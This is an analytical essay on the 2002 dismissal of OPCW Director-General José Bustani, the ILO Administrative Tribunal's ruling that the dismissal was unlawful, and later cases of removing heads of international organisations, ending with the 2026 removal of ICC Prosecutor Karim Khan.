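UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 in a dispute with the government and had not returned. Iraq was not a member of the OPCW, and Bustani stepped up his efforts to recruit it and other Arab states. He argued that this was his job, because the Conference had instructed him to seek universal membership and UN Security Council Resolution 687 called on Iraq to join the Convention. At the Security Council's request, the OPCW had already helped deal with toxic chemicals left in the UN inspectors' laboratory in Baghdad. Bustani then suggested that Iraqi membership, and the OPCW inspections that came with it, could break the deadlock.

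The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, controlled the UN's inspections but would not have controlled the OPCW's. The US paper accused Bustani of trying to impose the OPCW and the Convention's limits on a matter for the Security Council. Bustani replied that he had only given advice, which the Council was free to reject.

American officials denied at the time that Iraq was why they wanted him out. An unnamed State Department official told Reuters in March 2002 that Bustani's claim to be standing in the way of an invasion was "silly" and a sign of his "inflated ego". In 2003 Bolton told the AP that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. This is an odd denial, because if Iraq was outside Bustani's responsibilities, his work on it was a reason to object to him. The US paper had made that objection.

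Two of Bolton's former colleagues, Avis Bohlen and Ralph Earle, contradicted him when the AP interviewed them in 2005. Both said that recruiting new members was part of the Director-General's job, though they thought Bustani should have consulted Washington first. Bohlen called the Iraq initiative the "coup de grace" and said, "It was that that made Bolton decide he had to go." Earle, a veteran arms negotiator who had worked in Bolton's bureau, put more weight on management. He and others in the bureau had become unhappy with the way Bustani ran the agency, and he said that Bustani "had a big ego" and "did things on his own".

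Bob Rigg, Bustani's former aide, thought the Americans wanted the OPCW kept out of Iraq because they could not rely on it "to come up with the findings the U.S. wanted". Reimann, who had chaired the special session, was more cautious. He said many people believed the US delegation wanted no meddling in Iraq, and "that could be the case".

According to the AP, Iraq's chemical weapons were gone by the early 1990s, so Bustani's inspectors would have found nothing, which would have weakened the American case for war. After the invasion, US-led search teams found only remnants of the pre-1991 arsenal. But American officials who sincerely believed in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons would also have objected to the OPCW's involvement, for fear that its inspectors would miss the weapons and declare the country clean. The objection therefore does not show that the officials were afraid of the truth.

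Bustani probably could not have prevented the war either. Iraq would have had to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States would then have had to accept what the inspectors reported. UN inspectors did return to Iraq in November 2002, and the United States still invaded four months later.

### Weighing the explanations

The two best-known independent assessments appeared just before the vote. The journalist George Monbiot called the campaign against Bustani a "coup" that would help to make war the only way of dealing with Iraq's weapons. Trevor Findlay, who headed the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), a London institute that studies how to monitor treaties, called this "one-sided and misleading". He thought the American effort "ham fisted" and blamed the United States for not paying its dues, but he also wrote that the OPCW's management and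 transparency left "a lot to be desired".

Douglas Scott, president of the Markland Group, a Canadian organisation concerned with disarmament treaties, reviewed the thirty complaints and found no legal ground for dismissal in any. He would have accepted as grounds corruption, disregard of directions from the Conference or the Council, or acts beyond the Director-General's legal powers, but the United States had alleged none of these. About a quarter of the complaints, he noted, resulted from an inadequate budget, for which the United States bore much of the blame.

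Findlay and Scott could both be right. Bustani may have been a difficult manager who delegated too little and let his budgets become unrealistic, but did nothing that justified his removal. The GAO's findings fit that view, at least on the budget.

The United States most likely acted from mixed motives, since the people involved gave different reasons and had little need to agree on one. Earle mainly cited management, Brugger's source cited Gee, and Bohlen cited Iraq, at least as Bolton's reason. Bohlen's evidence deserves the most weight on that point, because she was Bolton's deputy during the campaign and was contradicting her own former department. But she was speaking three years later, while the Senate was considering Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the UN, and she was describing Bolton's deciding motive rather than the whole government's. The complaints also overlapped. When Bustani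 acted on Iraq without consulting Washington, he showed the independent streak that Earle and Mahley disliked in general.

The position of America's allies suggests that Iraq was not the only reason for Bustani's removal. Germany backed the campaign against him from the start but opposed the invasion a year later, so it presumably had some other reason. That reason need not have been his management, though. In Mills's account, Mahley said that the European Union wanted Bustani to resign for the good of the OPCW "given the intransigence of the United States", which was threatening to withhold its funding. European support may therefore reflect how seriously governments took that threat more than whether they believed the charges.

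The AP noted that, according to an official document disclosed in 2005, Tony Blair agreed in April 2002 to join an eventual attack on Iraq, two weeks before Britain voted to dismiss Bustani. This timing proves very little, because Britain's ambassador had already told Bustani in March to resign.

An independent inquiry could have settled some of these disputes. Bustani offered to submit to an inquiry by any independent body, including through the UN Secretary-General, but the United States told the Council that it was unwilling to accept one. He said that Washington feared the inquiry would clear him. The Americans may also have thought it would take too long, since Mahley called the crisis "acute" and said there was little time to correct it. Investigators could have questioned the five governments that Bustani had supposedly threatened, found out why Gee lost some of his functions, and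 traced the document of 5 April. They would probably have learned much less about American motives, since that evidence was in Washington. But if they had cleared Bustani, the United States would have found it very hard to keep citing mismanagement as its reason for removing him.

The GAO had also planned a comprehensive review of the OPCW's management, at Senator Jesse Helms's request. It began work in January 2002, the month in which US diplomats first approached Brazil. When its staff visited The Hague in May, OPCW and State Department officials restricted whom they could meet. Bustani had left in April, so he did not impose these restrictions. The staff met Gee and a few others, but not the Verification Division, the Legal Adviser or the office responsible for internal audits. The GAO reported only on the budget, saying that it could not assess how the OPCW managed its staff. The State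 Department disputed that the restrictions had forced the GAO to narrow its review, but the GAO stood by its account.

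## Whether the members may dismiss at will: the legal arguments and the tribunal's ruling

When the Conference voted on 22 April 2002, its members had not agreed on whether they could dismiss a Director-General. The United States claimed that they could do so at will, meaning before the term ended and for any reason or none. The OPCW's Legal Adviser had concluded that the members could not end an appointment early, and made no exceptions. Removal for cause is a middle position, under which members may end an appointment early only on listed grounds, such as grave misconduct, and after a fair procedure. In July 2003 the ILO's Administrative Tribunal adopted something close to removal for cause, although nothing in the OPCW's rules provided for it.

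### The argument for dismissal at will

The argument that the members may dismiss the Director-General rests first on the Conference's powers under the Convention. The Conference is the OPCW's principal organ, and Article VIII lets it decide any matter within the Convention's scope (paragraph 19) and appoint the Director-General (paragraph 21). The argument also rests on the assumption that whoever can appoint an official can dismiss that official unless a rule forbids it, and no rule in the Convention expressly forbids dismissing the Director-General.

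The day after the vote, Mahley, the head of the US delegation, gave a speech warning future Directors-General against pushing the boundaries. Disarmament Diplomacy printed much of it. Mahley compared the Conference to a company's shareholders, the Executive Council to its board of directors and the Director-General to its chief executive. The members appoint the Director-General, he said, and "he serves at their pleasure". Mahley wanted a Director-General who promoted the Convention energetically and had reasonable freedom to manage, but he thought the members could withdraw that freedom and dismiss the Director-General whenever they chose.

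The comparison has some merit. An agency head spends other people's money and has to answer to somebody for it. If most governments really had stopped trusting Bustani, keeping him for three more years could have harmed the OPCW, because it depends on those governments to adopt its budget and let its inspectors in.

But in most companies the board, not the shareholders, dismisses the chief executive, and in March the OPCW's equivalent of a board had declined even to ask Bustani to resign. The OPCW's members also promise under paragraph 47 not to influence the Director-General, a promise shareholders do not usually make about a chief executive. The biggest difference is that the OPCW inspects its members. This makes the Director-General more like a bank regulator, whom few depositors would trust if the banks could dismiss him by a vote.

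Before the tribunal, the OPCW's lawyers argued more cautiously that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that endangered the organisation's effective functioning, and was therefore a legitimate reason to end the appointment. In practice, this argument gives a Director-General hardly any more protection than Mahley's, because the members can establish a loss of confidence simply by voting.

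Paragraph 19 is also a doubtful basis for a power to dismiss. If it allowed the Conference to do anything connected with the Convention, the drafters would hardly have needed to list the Conference's powers in paragraph 21. The list suggests that they did not regard paragraph 19 as a source of every power they had left out, although this is not decisive, since treaty drafters often repeat themselves.

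### The argument that the term cannot be cut short

The Legal Adviser gave Bustani the argument against dismissal at will on 15 March 2002, a week before the Council voted. The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) reproduces it. Paragraph 43 fixes the term at four years, and the Convention has no provision for ending it sooner. The members could have let Bustani go by declining to renew his appointment in 2000, but they renewed it. The Convention forbids governments to instruct the Director-General or to influence him in his work, and the Legal Adviser inferred that they also may not take any action against him that would jeopardise his independence, including dismissing him.

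In his complaint to the tribunal, Bustani also argued that the Conference has only the powers the Convention gives it, and that the Convention lets it appoint a Director-General or renew his term but not dismiss him. He allowed an exception for a criminal or "quasi-criminal" offence. If he is right, the absence of a removal clause counts against dismissal, whereas on Mahley's view it counts in favour.

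Bustani also argued that the Conference could not dismiss him without a recommendation from the Council, since it needs one to appoint. The OPCW had said that the Council had considered only an invitation to resign, so the Conference was not hearing an appeal against the Council's vote. Bustani replied that, if so, the Council had never recommended his dismissal. His argument works only if dismissal must follow the same procedure as appointment, and the Convention does not settle that either.

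The Legal Adviser's opinion has weaknesses too. It does not discuss paragraphs 19 and 21, on which any defence of the dismissal would have to rely. It is also too broad, because read literally it would protect a Director-General who sold advance notice of inspections to the governments concerned. Finally, paragraph 47 binds each State Party, but the decision to dismiss came from the Conference, to which the Director-General is responsible under paragraph 46. One could answer that the Conference consists of the same States Parties, and that their promise not to influence him would mean little if they could break it by voting together.

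Some governments may have discounted the opinion because the Legal Adviser worked under Bustani. But the Legal Adviser was also the OPCW's lawyer, and later that year the organisation had to argue against the opinion before the tribunal.

### Whether the tribunal could hear the case

Bustani and the OPCW exchanged two rounds of written argument between July 2002 and March 2003. Neither asked for a hearing. The Administrative Tribunal spent about half of its reasoning on whether it could hear the complaint, because the OPCW objected on several grounds.

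The OPCW had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over disputes with its staff, but its lawyers argued that the Director-General was not a staff member. Under the Staff Regulations, staff members work under the Director-General's authority, and the Staff Rules apply to people he has appointed. The lawyers' argument was that neither provision could describe the Director-General himself.

The judges disagreed, holding that Bustani, as head of the Technical Secretariat, was the OPCW's "foremost 'official'" and received benefits under the staff rules as other senior officials did. They also quoted paragraph 46 of Article VIII, which refers to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff". The word "other" implies that the Director-General is also a member of the staff, though the judges did not say so. The OPCW had also counted the Director-General among its officials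 in its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. The agreement could not give the tribunal jurisdiction, but it showed how the OPCW had used the word "official" before it had any reason to exclude Bustani.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had noticed the same gap in its own rules. In 1999 it decided to add a clause to its Director-General's contract that gave the tribunal jurisdiction. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction without such a clause. The judges replied that UNESCO had cleared up a possible doubt about its own contract, and that this did not mean other organizations' contracts excluded the tribunal's jurisdiction.

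The OPCW had a better point in the tribunal's own case law. Earlier judgments had held that the tribunal had only the competence conferred on it, and that the parties had to agree expressly to any jurisdiction it would not otherwise have. In Bustani's case the judges instead asked whether the tribunal's Statute and the OPCW's declaration excluded him, and found that they did not. That looks like an easier test to meet, and it is defensible only because the judges had already decided that the word "official" covered him, so they were not extending their jurisdiction by implication.

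The OPCW's broadest objection was that staff could challenge only administrative decisions, and this was a political decision taken by its highest political organ. It relied on Judgment No. 209 of 1973, in which the tribunal had refused to review a resolution adopted by the supreme conference of the International Telecommunication Union. The judges thought that precedent irrelevant. They held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organisation's highest body makes it for political reasons. Had they ruled otherwise, an organisation could have avoided judicial review of any controversial dismissal by having its plenary body vote on it.

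OPCW staff normally have to go to an internal Appeals Council before they can go to the tribunal. Bustani would have had to ask a body set up under his own former authority to reconsider a decision of the Conference, and his successor would have taken the final decision. Both sides agreed that this made no sense. The OPCW concluded from this that the tribunal could not hear him, but the judges concluded that he could come to it directly.

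The judges reasoned mainly that unsuitable procedural rules cannot deprive an international civil servant of access to a judge. They added that a staff rule permitted direct appeals. This argument is less convincing than the rest, because the rule requires the Director-General's agreement and the OPCW had no Director-General when Bustani filed his complaint. The judges did not explain whose agreement would have counted.

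Sigrid Arlen, in a chapter of Petrović's *90 years of contribution of the Administrative Tribunal* (2017), traces that principle to a 1953 case in which the tribunal heard a former editor from the ILO's Paris office, partly because she might otherwise have had no court to turn to. In 1968 the tribunal held that anyone with more than a casual working link to an organisation has a right to judicial review. Arlen argues that this approach ultimately protects the organisations, because if the tribunal turned people away, national courts could take their cases on human rights grounds and start to question the organisations' immunity. In Bustani's case, the national court would presumably have been Dutch.

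The OPCW had suggested that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration. But arbitration normally requires both sides to agree, and a mediator could not have ordered the OPCW to pay him anything.

### Why the judges held the dismissal unlawful

Bustani did not win on every point. The Administrative Tribunal held that the members had convened the special session correctly, and that the Conference had broad competence to examine problems in the Secretariat as well as appoint its head. The judges did not hold that the Conference had no power to dismiss a Director-General.

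The judges objected to how the Conference had used its power, calling the reasons given for the dismissal "extremely vague". They were willing to assume that the majority had meant to endorse the American criticisms, which Bustani had answered, but the text it adopted mentioned only a lack of confidence. They concluded that the Conference had passed a genuine no-confidence motion.

Their central argument starts from the premise that international organisations cannot work properly unless their officials are independent. A limited term of office helps protect the independence of an organisation's head. If the appointing body could end that term in its "unfettered discretion", officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Dismissal at will would therefore violate the principles on which international organisations operate, including those in paragraphs 46 and 47.

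The disagreement with Mahley is about the purpose of a four-year term. It can be a maximum, which makes the members choose again after four years, or a guarantee that lets the head work for four years without fear of dismissal. If the head serves at the members' pleasure, the term is only a maximum. The tribunal treated it as a guarantee as well. The wording of paragraph 43 allows either reading, but the tribunal's fits better with the rest of Article VIII, because members could easily get around the article's ban on instructions if they could dismiss the head at will.

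The judges did not go as far as the Legal Adviser, accepting that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify a dismissal. But such a dismissal is a punishment, so the agency head must first be able to mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. The judges found that Bustani had received no procedural guarantee. He had replied to the charges in writing and spoken at the special session, but his audience consisted of government delegates, including those of the accusing government, and many of them had presumably arrived with voting instructions.

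The tribunal cited "the established case law of all international administrative tribunals" for its starting premise, but it did not name any earlier case about the dismissed head of an organisation. There may have been none. Klabbers's article *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004) lists the usual endings to clashes between member states and Directors-General: the dispute dies down, the head does not get another term, or the member leaves the organisation. The judges probably took a principle that earlier tribunals had developed for ordinary staff and applied it to the top post.

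The judges did not need to examine Bustani's remaining arguments because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on these grounds. He had also pleaded misuse of authority, saying that the Conference had acted because the United States threatened to withhold its contributions. The judges wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. But they made no finding that the United States had broken its promise under paragraph 47, and they could not have ordered it to do anything, since only the OPCW was a party to the case. They also did not decide whether the complaints about Bustani's management were true or, if so, whether they amounted to grave misconduct.

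The judgment also leaves unclear what the members could do about a head who is honest but incompetent, is too ill to work, or ignores the Conference's decisions. The judges mentioned only grave misconduct as a ground for dismissal. On a strict reading, the members would have to wait for an incompetent head's term to end. On a looser reading, the judges ruled out only an "unfettered" discretion, so the members could still write down other grounds in advance and have someone impartial apply them. The looser reading seems more workable, but the judgment does not establish it.

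### The remedy and its price

The tribunal set aside the decision of 22 April 2002. By the time it ruled, Pfirter had been Director-General for nearly a year, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. If he had, two people would have had a claim to the same office, but the tribunal would probably have awarded him money instead, as it did in a 1985 case, cited by Arlen, in which it thought reinstatement inappropriate.

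Bustani had asked for his pay for the remaining three years and three weeks of his term, his legal costs, and €1 million for the suffering the dismissal caused him, which he said he would give to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries. The tribunal awarded him €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. It also awarded him the salary and emoluments he would have received up to 12 May 2005, excluding his representation allowance and minus whatever the OPCW had already paid him on leaving.

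The tribunal did not put a figure on the lost pay, but Pfirter's salary gives an idea of its size. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set a net base salary of $142,813 a year for a Director-General with dependants. At that rate, Bustani's basic pay from his dismissal to the end of his term would have been

$$\$142{,}813 \times \left(3 + \frac{20}{365}\right) \approx \$436{,}000$$

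For illustration, the award would total about $388,000 at the $127,000 rate for a Director-General without dependants. The actual award may have been higher, because a Director-General also receives a cost-of-living supplement and other benefits, or lower after the OPCW deducted what it had already paid.

At the exchange rate of July 2003, $436,000 was roughly €390,000. The moral damages and costs bring the total to about €445,000, or around 0.7 per cent of the OPCW's 2002 budget. Before the vote, three ambassadors had put the cost of the dismissal at €217,335. If the €445,000 estimate is roughly right, the dismissal cost about twice as much as they had said.

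Would a bill of this size deter anyone? It probably would not have changed the vote in 2002.

Washington had reportedly threatened to withhold its contribution, which was worth over €12 million a year. Three weeks after the dismissal, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, the OPCW announced that the United States had paid it in full. A government that took the threat seriously would have considered €445,000 in damages cheap compared with losing the contribution.

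The OPCW pays damages out of funds that all its members provide, so Brazil and the other six states that voted against the dismissal also helped to pay the damages. The United States' own share would have been just under €100,000. Damages also shrink as a term runs down, which weakens the financial protection. With six months left, the same calculation gives about $71,000 in basic pay.

The timing of the ruling matters at least as much as the money. It came almost 15 months after the dismissal, and nothing had kept Bustani in office in the meantime. A government that wants a Director-General removed quickly can therefore still succeed, even if the organisation later loses the case.

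The judgment may also deter dismissals because a hesitant government would find it much harder now than in 2002 to tell itself that the law is unclear. The next three Directors-General after Bustani each served two full terms, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, because the members may have been content with all three.

### Employee or constitutional officer

Lawyers who wrote about the judgment were interested in how a court for employment disputes had come to overrule the plenary body of a treaty organisation. A *Casenote* on the ruling points out that the head of an international organisation is both an employee with a contract and part of the organisation's constitutional structure, with his own responsibilities under the treaty. According to the note, the tribunal treated Bustani simply as an employee as far as possible and only occasionally considered his constitutional role.

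Klabbers asks in his subtitle whether the judgment was "constitutionalism in disguise", by which he broadly means law that limits what an organisation may do. He argues that the tribunal took a shortcut by stripping the politics out of a highly political decision to subject it to the rule of law, without admitting that it was doing so. According to the note, the ruling mostly stays within employment law, but in his view the judges used employment law as cover for reviewing a political organ.

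If the Director-General is just an employee, the members can break his contract and compensate him for the breach. But compensation does not make the dismissal lawful if his fixed term is part of how the treaty divides power between the organs. The judgment contains elements of both views. Its argument about pressure and political change concerns the organisation as a whole and would make little sense if only Bustani's contract were at stake, but the remedy was what any wrongly dismissed official might expect.

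A Brazilian law article, *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, makes a larger claim for the ruling, that it consolidated the autonomy of international organisations. That is a little generous, since the OPCW was the defendant and lost. The judges protected the head of one OPCW organ against another organ, whose majority had claimed to be saving the organisation.

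As political context for the case, Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, mentions that Robert Watson, a scientist and critic of US climate policy, lost the chair of the UN's climate panel the same week Bustani lost his post. Governments had voted for another candidate when Watson's term ended. The tribunal's reasoning would not have helped Watson, because it protects an agency head only until the term ends.

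The ruling's reach also depends on which tribunal an organisation uses. Arlen contrasts the judgment with a 2009 pension case in which the United Nations' own tribunal held that Kofi Annan had stopped being a staff member when he became Secretary-General. The General Assembly had appointed him and set his terms, whereas the Secretary-General appoints the staff. This is very close to the argument that the OPCW had lost. The case concerned a pension rather than a dismissal, but a Secretary-General removed in mid-term could not count on being treated as Bustani was.

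The ILO's tribunal has continued to read the word "official" broadly. In 2014 it noted that the judges of the International Criminal Court were undisputedly officials of that court and, as in Bustani's case, referred to the headquarters agreement. Guy Ryder, the ILO's Director-General, wrote in Petrović that about 60 organisations besides the ILO had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction by 2017. If one of those organisations dismissed its head, the head could rely fairly directly on Judgment No. 2232, unless the organisation's rules clearly excluded the head from the tribunal.

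### The contract since 2002

The Conference adopted new terms of appointment for the Director-General on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani had filed his complaint. The terms set out the salary, the allowances and the rent for an official residence. They allow the Director-General to resign by giving the Council six months' written notice, whereas the American motion of March 2002 had given Bustani ten days to agree to leave. They do not provide for removal or mention the tribunal. The members therefore left the same gap in Pfirter's contract that their lawyers were about to use against Bustani.

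The members have not filled this gap since. The OPCW's *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2005) authorised a contract on the 2002 terms for Pfirter's second term. The Conference did the same for his successor, Ahmet Üzümcü, in a decision of the same title (2013), and for Fernando Arias in another (2021). The OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025) applies the same terms to Sabrina Dallafior Matter, whose appointment runs to July 2030.

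The Council can adjust the terms, but only to keep them in line with those of other agency heads in the UN system or of the OPCW's staff. It could perhaps add a clause like UNESCO's on that basis, but it would struggle to justify a new power of dismissal. The main rule on removing a Director-General comes from the tribunal's judgment against the OPCW. The members may be satisfied with that rule, or they may prefer not to reopen an argument that divided them so badly.

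A recent case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) bears on whether the members could write dismissal at will into the next contract, because it shows how much difference an explicit rule can make. In March 2021 the new Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told the deputies she had inherited that they would have to leave before their terms ended that September. Two of them took the matter to the ILO's tribunal, which ruled in February 2026, according to a news report, Kanth's *Trade* (2026). The WTO's staff regulations allow it to end a contract early when its needs make that desirable, so the judges accepted the termination and awarded each man three months' salary, which was all they had claimed.

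A head's contract, however, might not be open to the same treatment as a deputy's. In its 1968 ruling on the right to judicial review, the tribunal held that individual contracts cannot override the general principles of international civil service law, and Bustani won partly on such principles. A Director-General dismissed under an at-will clause could argue that the clause was invalid, and the judges' description of unfettered discretion as an "unacceptable violation" would support that argument. An amendment to the Convention would be much harder to challenge, because the tribunal based part of its reasoning on Article VIII.

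## Removal for misconduct: grounds, investigation and who decides

In Bustani's case, the ILO's tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissing a Director-General before the end of a fixed term. Without that exception, a Director-General who sold advance notice of inspections could go on selling it until the term ran out.

The usual safeguard is removal for cause, which has four parts: grounds written in advance, an investigator who establishes the facts, a decision-maker who judges whether those facts meet a listed ground, and a review by someone who took no part in the decision. Each part depends on the others. Even carefully written grounds don't protect an agency head if the accuser also decides what happened, and if the decision-maker can ignore an honest investigation without giving reasons, the investigation achieves little.

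### Misconduct and what resembles it

Grave misconduct is a serious and culpable breach of the duties of office, such as taking bribes, abusing staff or secretly obeying a government. Poor performance, policy disagreement and lost confidence are different complaints, but in practice they are easy to confuse with misconduct. Bustani's removal in 2002 is a difficult example of nearly all of these.

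It is hard to say whether the offer in Mahley's document of 5 April 2002, to let the United States choose Bustani's deputy, was misconduct. If Bustani authorised it to save his own job, most definitions of misconduct would cover it, even though no money changed hands. A diplomat might still have called it a compromise.

Continuing with the OPCW's unrealistic budgets after the auditor's warnings was bad management. It would have been misconduct if Bustani had known the figures were wrong and presented them to the Council as sound, but nobody showed that he had. The case is hard to classify because it depends on what he knew, which a vote cannot establish.

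Bustani and Washington disagreed about policy on Iraq. The Conference had never told him to leave Iraq out of his search for new members. If it had voted to stop him and he had continued, he would have been defying the body he answered to.

Lost confidence is the hardest complaint to deal with, because it can be real without being the head's fault. If the states that pay half of an agency's budget refuse to deal with its head, the agency suffers even when the head has done nothing wrong. But if that damage is enough to justify removal, any large contributor can create the grounds by withdrawing its cooperation. A rule of removal for cause therefore has to exclude lost confidence, even though this may sometimes leave an agency working poorly for the rest of the head's term.

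### Who investigates the head

An organisation's internal investigators normally report to its head, so they can hardly investigate a complaint against that person. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which examines how organisations across the UN system are run, reviewed the investigation function in 2020. It recommended that governing bodies without a formal procedure for complaints against executive heads adopt one by the end of 2021. It also recommended that chief investigators be able to open cases without the head's approval, serve limited and preferably non-renewable terms, and be appointed or dismissed only with the governing body's consent. An agency head needs much the same protections against member states in order to act independently of them.

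The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to Latin American and Caribbean governments, hired an outside US law firm, Davis Polk, to investigate its president, Mauricio Claver-Carone, in 2022. The bank's directors had received an anonymous complaint that he was in a relationship with a subordinate. According to press accounts of its confidential report, the firm found evidence of a relationship and noted that he had raised the woman's pay substantially. He denied the relationship. On 22 September the directors voted unanimously to recommend his dismissal, and on 26 September the governors, who represent the member states and vote according to their shareholdings, ended his appointment two years into a five-year term.

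Claver-Carone was Donald Trump's nominee, and the Biden administration, which controlled about 30 per cent of the votes, supported his dismissal, so there was an obvious reason to suspect a political motive. The outside inquiry made it much harder to attribute the case to a change of party in Washington, because the directors could point to findings that no government had written. Claver-Carone complained, however, that he had not been able to see and answer the final report before the vote. The IDB's founding agreement lists no grounds for removal and says only that the president leaves office when the governors so decide. The governors could therefore have dismissed him without any inquiry. The directors chose to hold one as a precaution, and a future board would not have to.

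The World Health Organization (WHO) had an easier task with Takeshi Kasai, its regional director for the Western Pacific, because he had a superior. Staff accused him of racist and abusive behaviour, which he denied. The Director-General put him on leave in August 2022 while WHO's investigators, who did not work for Kasai, examined the complaints. They found misconduct, including harassment. The region's governments and WHO's Executive Board, which together choose a regional director, considered the findings in private, and WHO announced his dismissal on 8 March 2023, with less than 11 months of his term left.

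Kasai's case shows the value of keeping investigators independent of both the accused and the governments. Japan had nominated him, and the complaints included a claim that he shared sensitive vaccine information with Tokyo. If governments had gathered the evidence, they could have accused one another of protecting or attacking Japan's candidate. But the head of an organisation has no superior who can suspend him, so the WHO procedure cannot be applied unchanged at that level.

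### A court that asked for the evidence

Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, governor of the country's central bank, in February 2018 on suspicion of taking a bribe, and then barred him from his duties. The EU treaties protect national governors from their own governments because they sit on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. Under Article 14.2 of the ECB's statute, a state may relieve a governor of office only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct, and he or the ECB can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

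Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and the European Central Bank both challenged his suspension at the EU Court of Justice. Latvia argued that Article 14.2 of the statute of the European System of Central Banks did not apply because it had only suspended him. The court rejected this in February 2019, because a government could otherwise evade the protection by suspending a governor indefinitely. It annulled the suspension because Latvia had not submitted sufficient indications that he had committed serious misconduct. It did not decide whether he was guilty of a crime.

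This court review is the strongest safeguard in any of these cases. The court was independent of the government that had acted, could restore Rimšēvičs to his post, and required the accuser to produce evidence. The ruling still took a year. Defenders of independence should also admit that it returned to office a man whom a Latvian court convicted of bribery in 2023, a verdict he said he would appeal. He served until his term ended in December 2019. The judges annulled his removal because Latvia had not shown them enough to justify it, which did not mean that the accusation was invented, and a government acting on a pretext would have failed in the same way.

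### Karim Khan and Article 46

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. In 2021 its member states elected Karim Khan, a British barrister, as Prosecutor for nine years. He ran his own office and decided whom to investigate, including leaders of powerful states, though he did not head the whole court. His case is the hardest here because serious allegations against him coincided with a US campaign against the court.

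Article 46 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, permits removal for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. Removing a Prosecutor requires an absolute majority of all member states, voting by secret ballot in the Assembly of States Parties, where every member state is represented. Judges have more protection, because two thirds of the other judges must first recommend removal and two thirds of the member states must then agree.

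FIDH's *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), a guide by six human rights and victims' groups, sets out how the International Criminal Court's rules define serious misconduct. The conduct must be incompatible with official functions and must seriously harm, or be likely to harm, the administration of justice, the court's internal functioning or its standing. Harm to the court's standing is an unreliable criterion, since an opponent can cause it by publicising an accusation. The requirement that the conduct itself be incompatible with the office therefore has to be the main safeguard.

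On 3 May 2024 a third party told the court's own oversight office that Khan had harassed a woman on his staff. The woman declined to make a formal complaint, and the office did not investigate. On 20 May Khan applied for arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, his defence minister and three Hamas leaders. When the allegations became public that October, Khan denied them and asked the oversight office to investigate. The Assembly's president instead asked the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services to do so, partly because the court's own office saw a risk of perceived conflicts of interest. Choosing an outside investigator was in the spirit of the Joint Inspection Unit's advice.

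### The gap between the investigators and the judges

The UN investigators delivered their report in December 2025. It remains confidential, but according to press accounts summarised by FIDH, they found evidence supporting the woman's account of non-consensual sexual contact, and evidence of retaliation against two employees who had reported it. Khan's lawyers stress that none of the report's 137 findings concluded that he had committed misconduct (Alacaci and Guldogan, 2026, *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan*). Both descriptions can be accurate, because the investigators' task was to gather facts and leave others to decide whether those facts legally amounted to misconduct.

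That task fell to three outside judges, who advised the Bureau, the Assembly's 21-member executive committee. In March 2026 they were "unanimously of the opinion" that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty, according to extracts published by Middle East Eye. They required proof beyond reasonable doubt. In their 85-page advice, the judges criticised the UN inquiry for leaving inconsistencies between the two accounts unresolved, but they did not cross-examine witnesses, according to Irish Legal News' *ICC governing body to assess judges' advice in Karim Khan misconduct case*.

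Khan's supporters overstated the judges' conclusion when they said it cleared him. FIDH notes that the judges also reportedly said they could not determine definitively whether the misconduct had occurred. But the Bureau had told them to classify the facts in the UN report and make no factual findings of their own. Resolving conflicting accounts of what happened in private requires someone to question both people and decide whom to believe. The investigators had not done this, the judges had no mandate to do it, and the decision passed to diplomats.

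The standard of proof was also disputed. Opinio Juris' *The Standard of Proof in ICC Disciplinary Proceedings* (2026), a post on an international law blog, argues that the judges were right to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the court falls under the ILO's tribunal, which requires that standard before an organisation disciplines anyone. The UN's appeals tribunal requires only "clear and convincing evidence". In early 2026 the ILO's tribunal set aside a dismissal for sexual harassment at the International Telecommunication Union, partly because the internal appeal body had not explained which standard it was applying. FIDH replies that nobody has established whether the tribunal's rules for staff apply to an elected Prosecutor. The members could have settled the standard before anyone knew whom it would favour. A second post, Opinio Juris' *Institutional Design and Disciplinary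 Legality at the International Criminal Court* (2026), adds that the rules don't make clear how much weight the investigators' findings and the judges' advice should carry.

On 1 April the Bureau voted to continue, reportedly by 15 to 4 with two abstentions, according to ABILA (2026), a committee of American international lawyers. Diplomats told Middle East Eye that its members had not yet decided at that point what misconduct they thought Khan had committed. In June the Bureau suspended him and concluded that he had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior colleague and should be dismissed, according to two copies of the decision seen by van den Berg (2026).

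This finding matched neither side's account. Khan denied any sexual relationship, and the woman said the contact was not consensual. A tribunal may reasonably find a lesser wrong proved when it cannot be sure of a greater one, and a relationship with someone so junior could well be serious misconduct in itself. But the accused should know which charge he is answering, and Khan made written submissions in May, a month before the Bureau reached its finding.

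### The vote of 24 July 2026

The Assembly met in New York and voted in private. According to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026), 82 states voted to remove Khan, 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The other 15 members did not vote. He was the first Prosecutor the court's members had removed.

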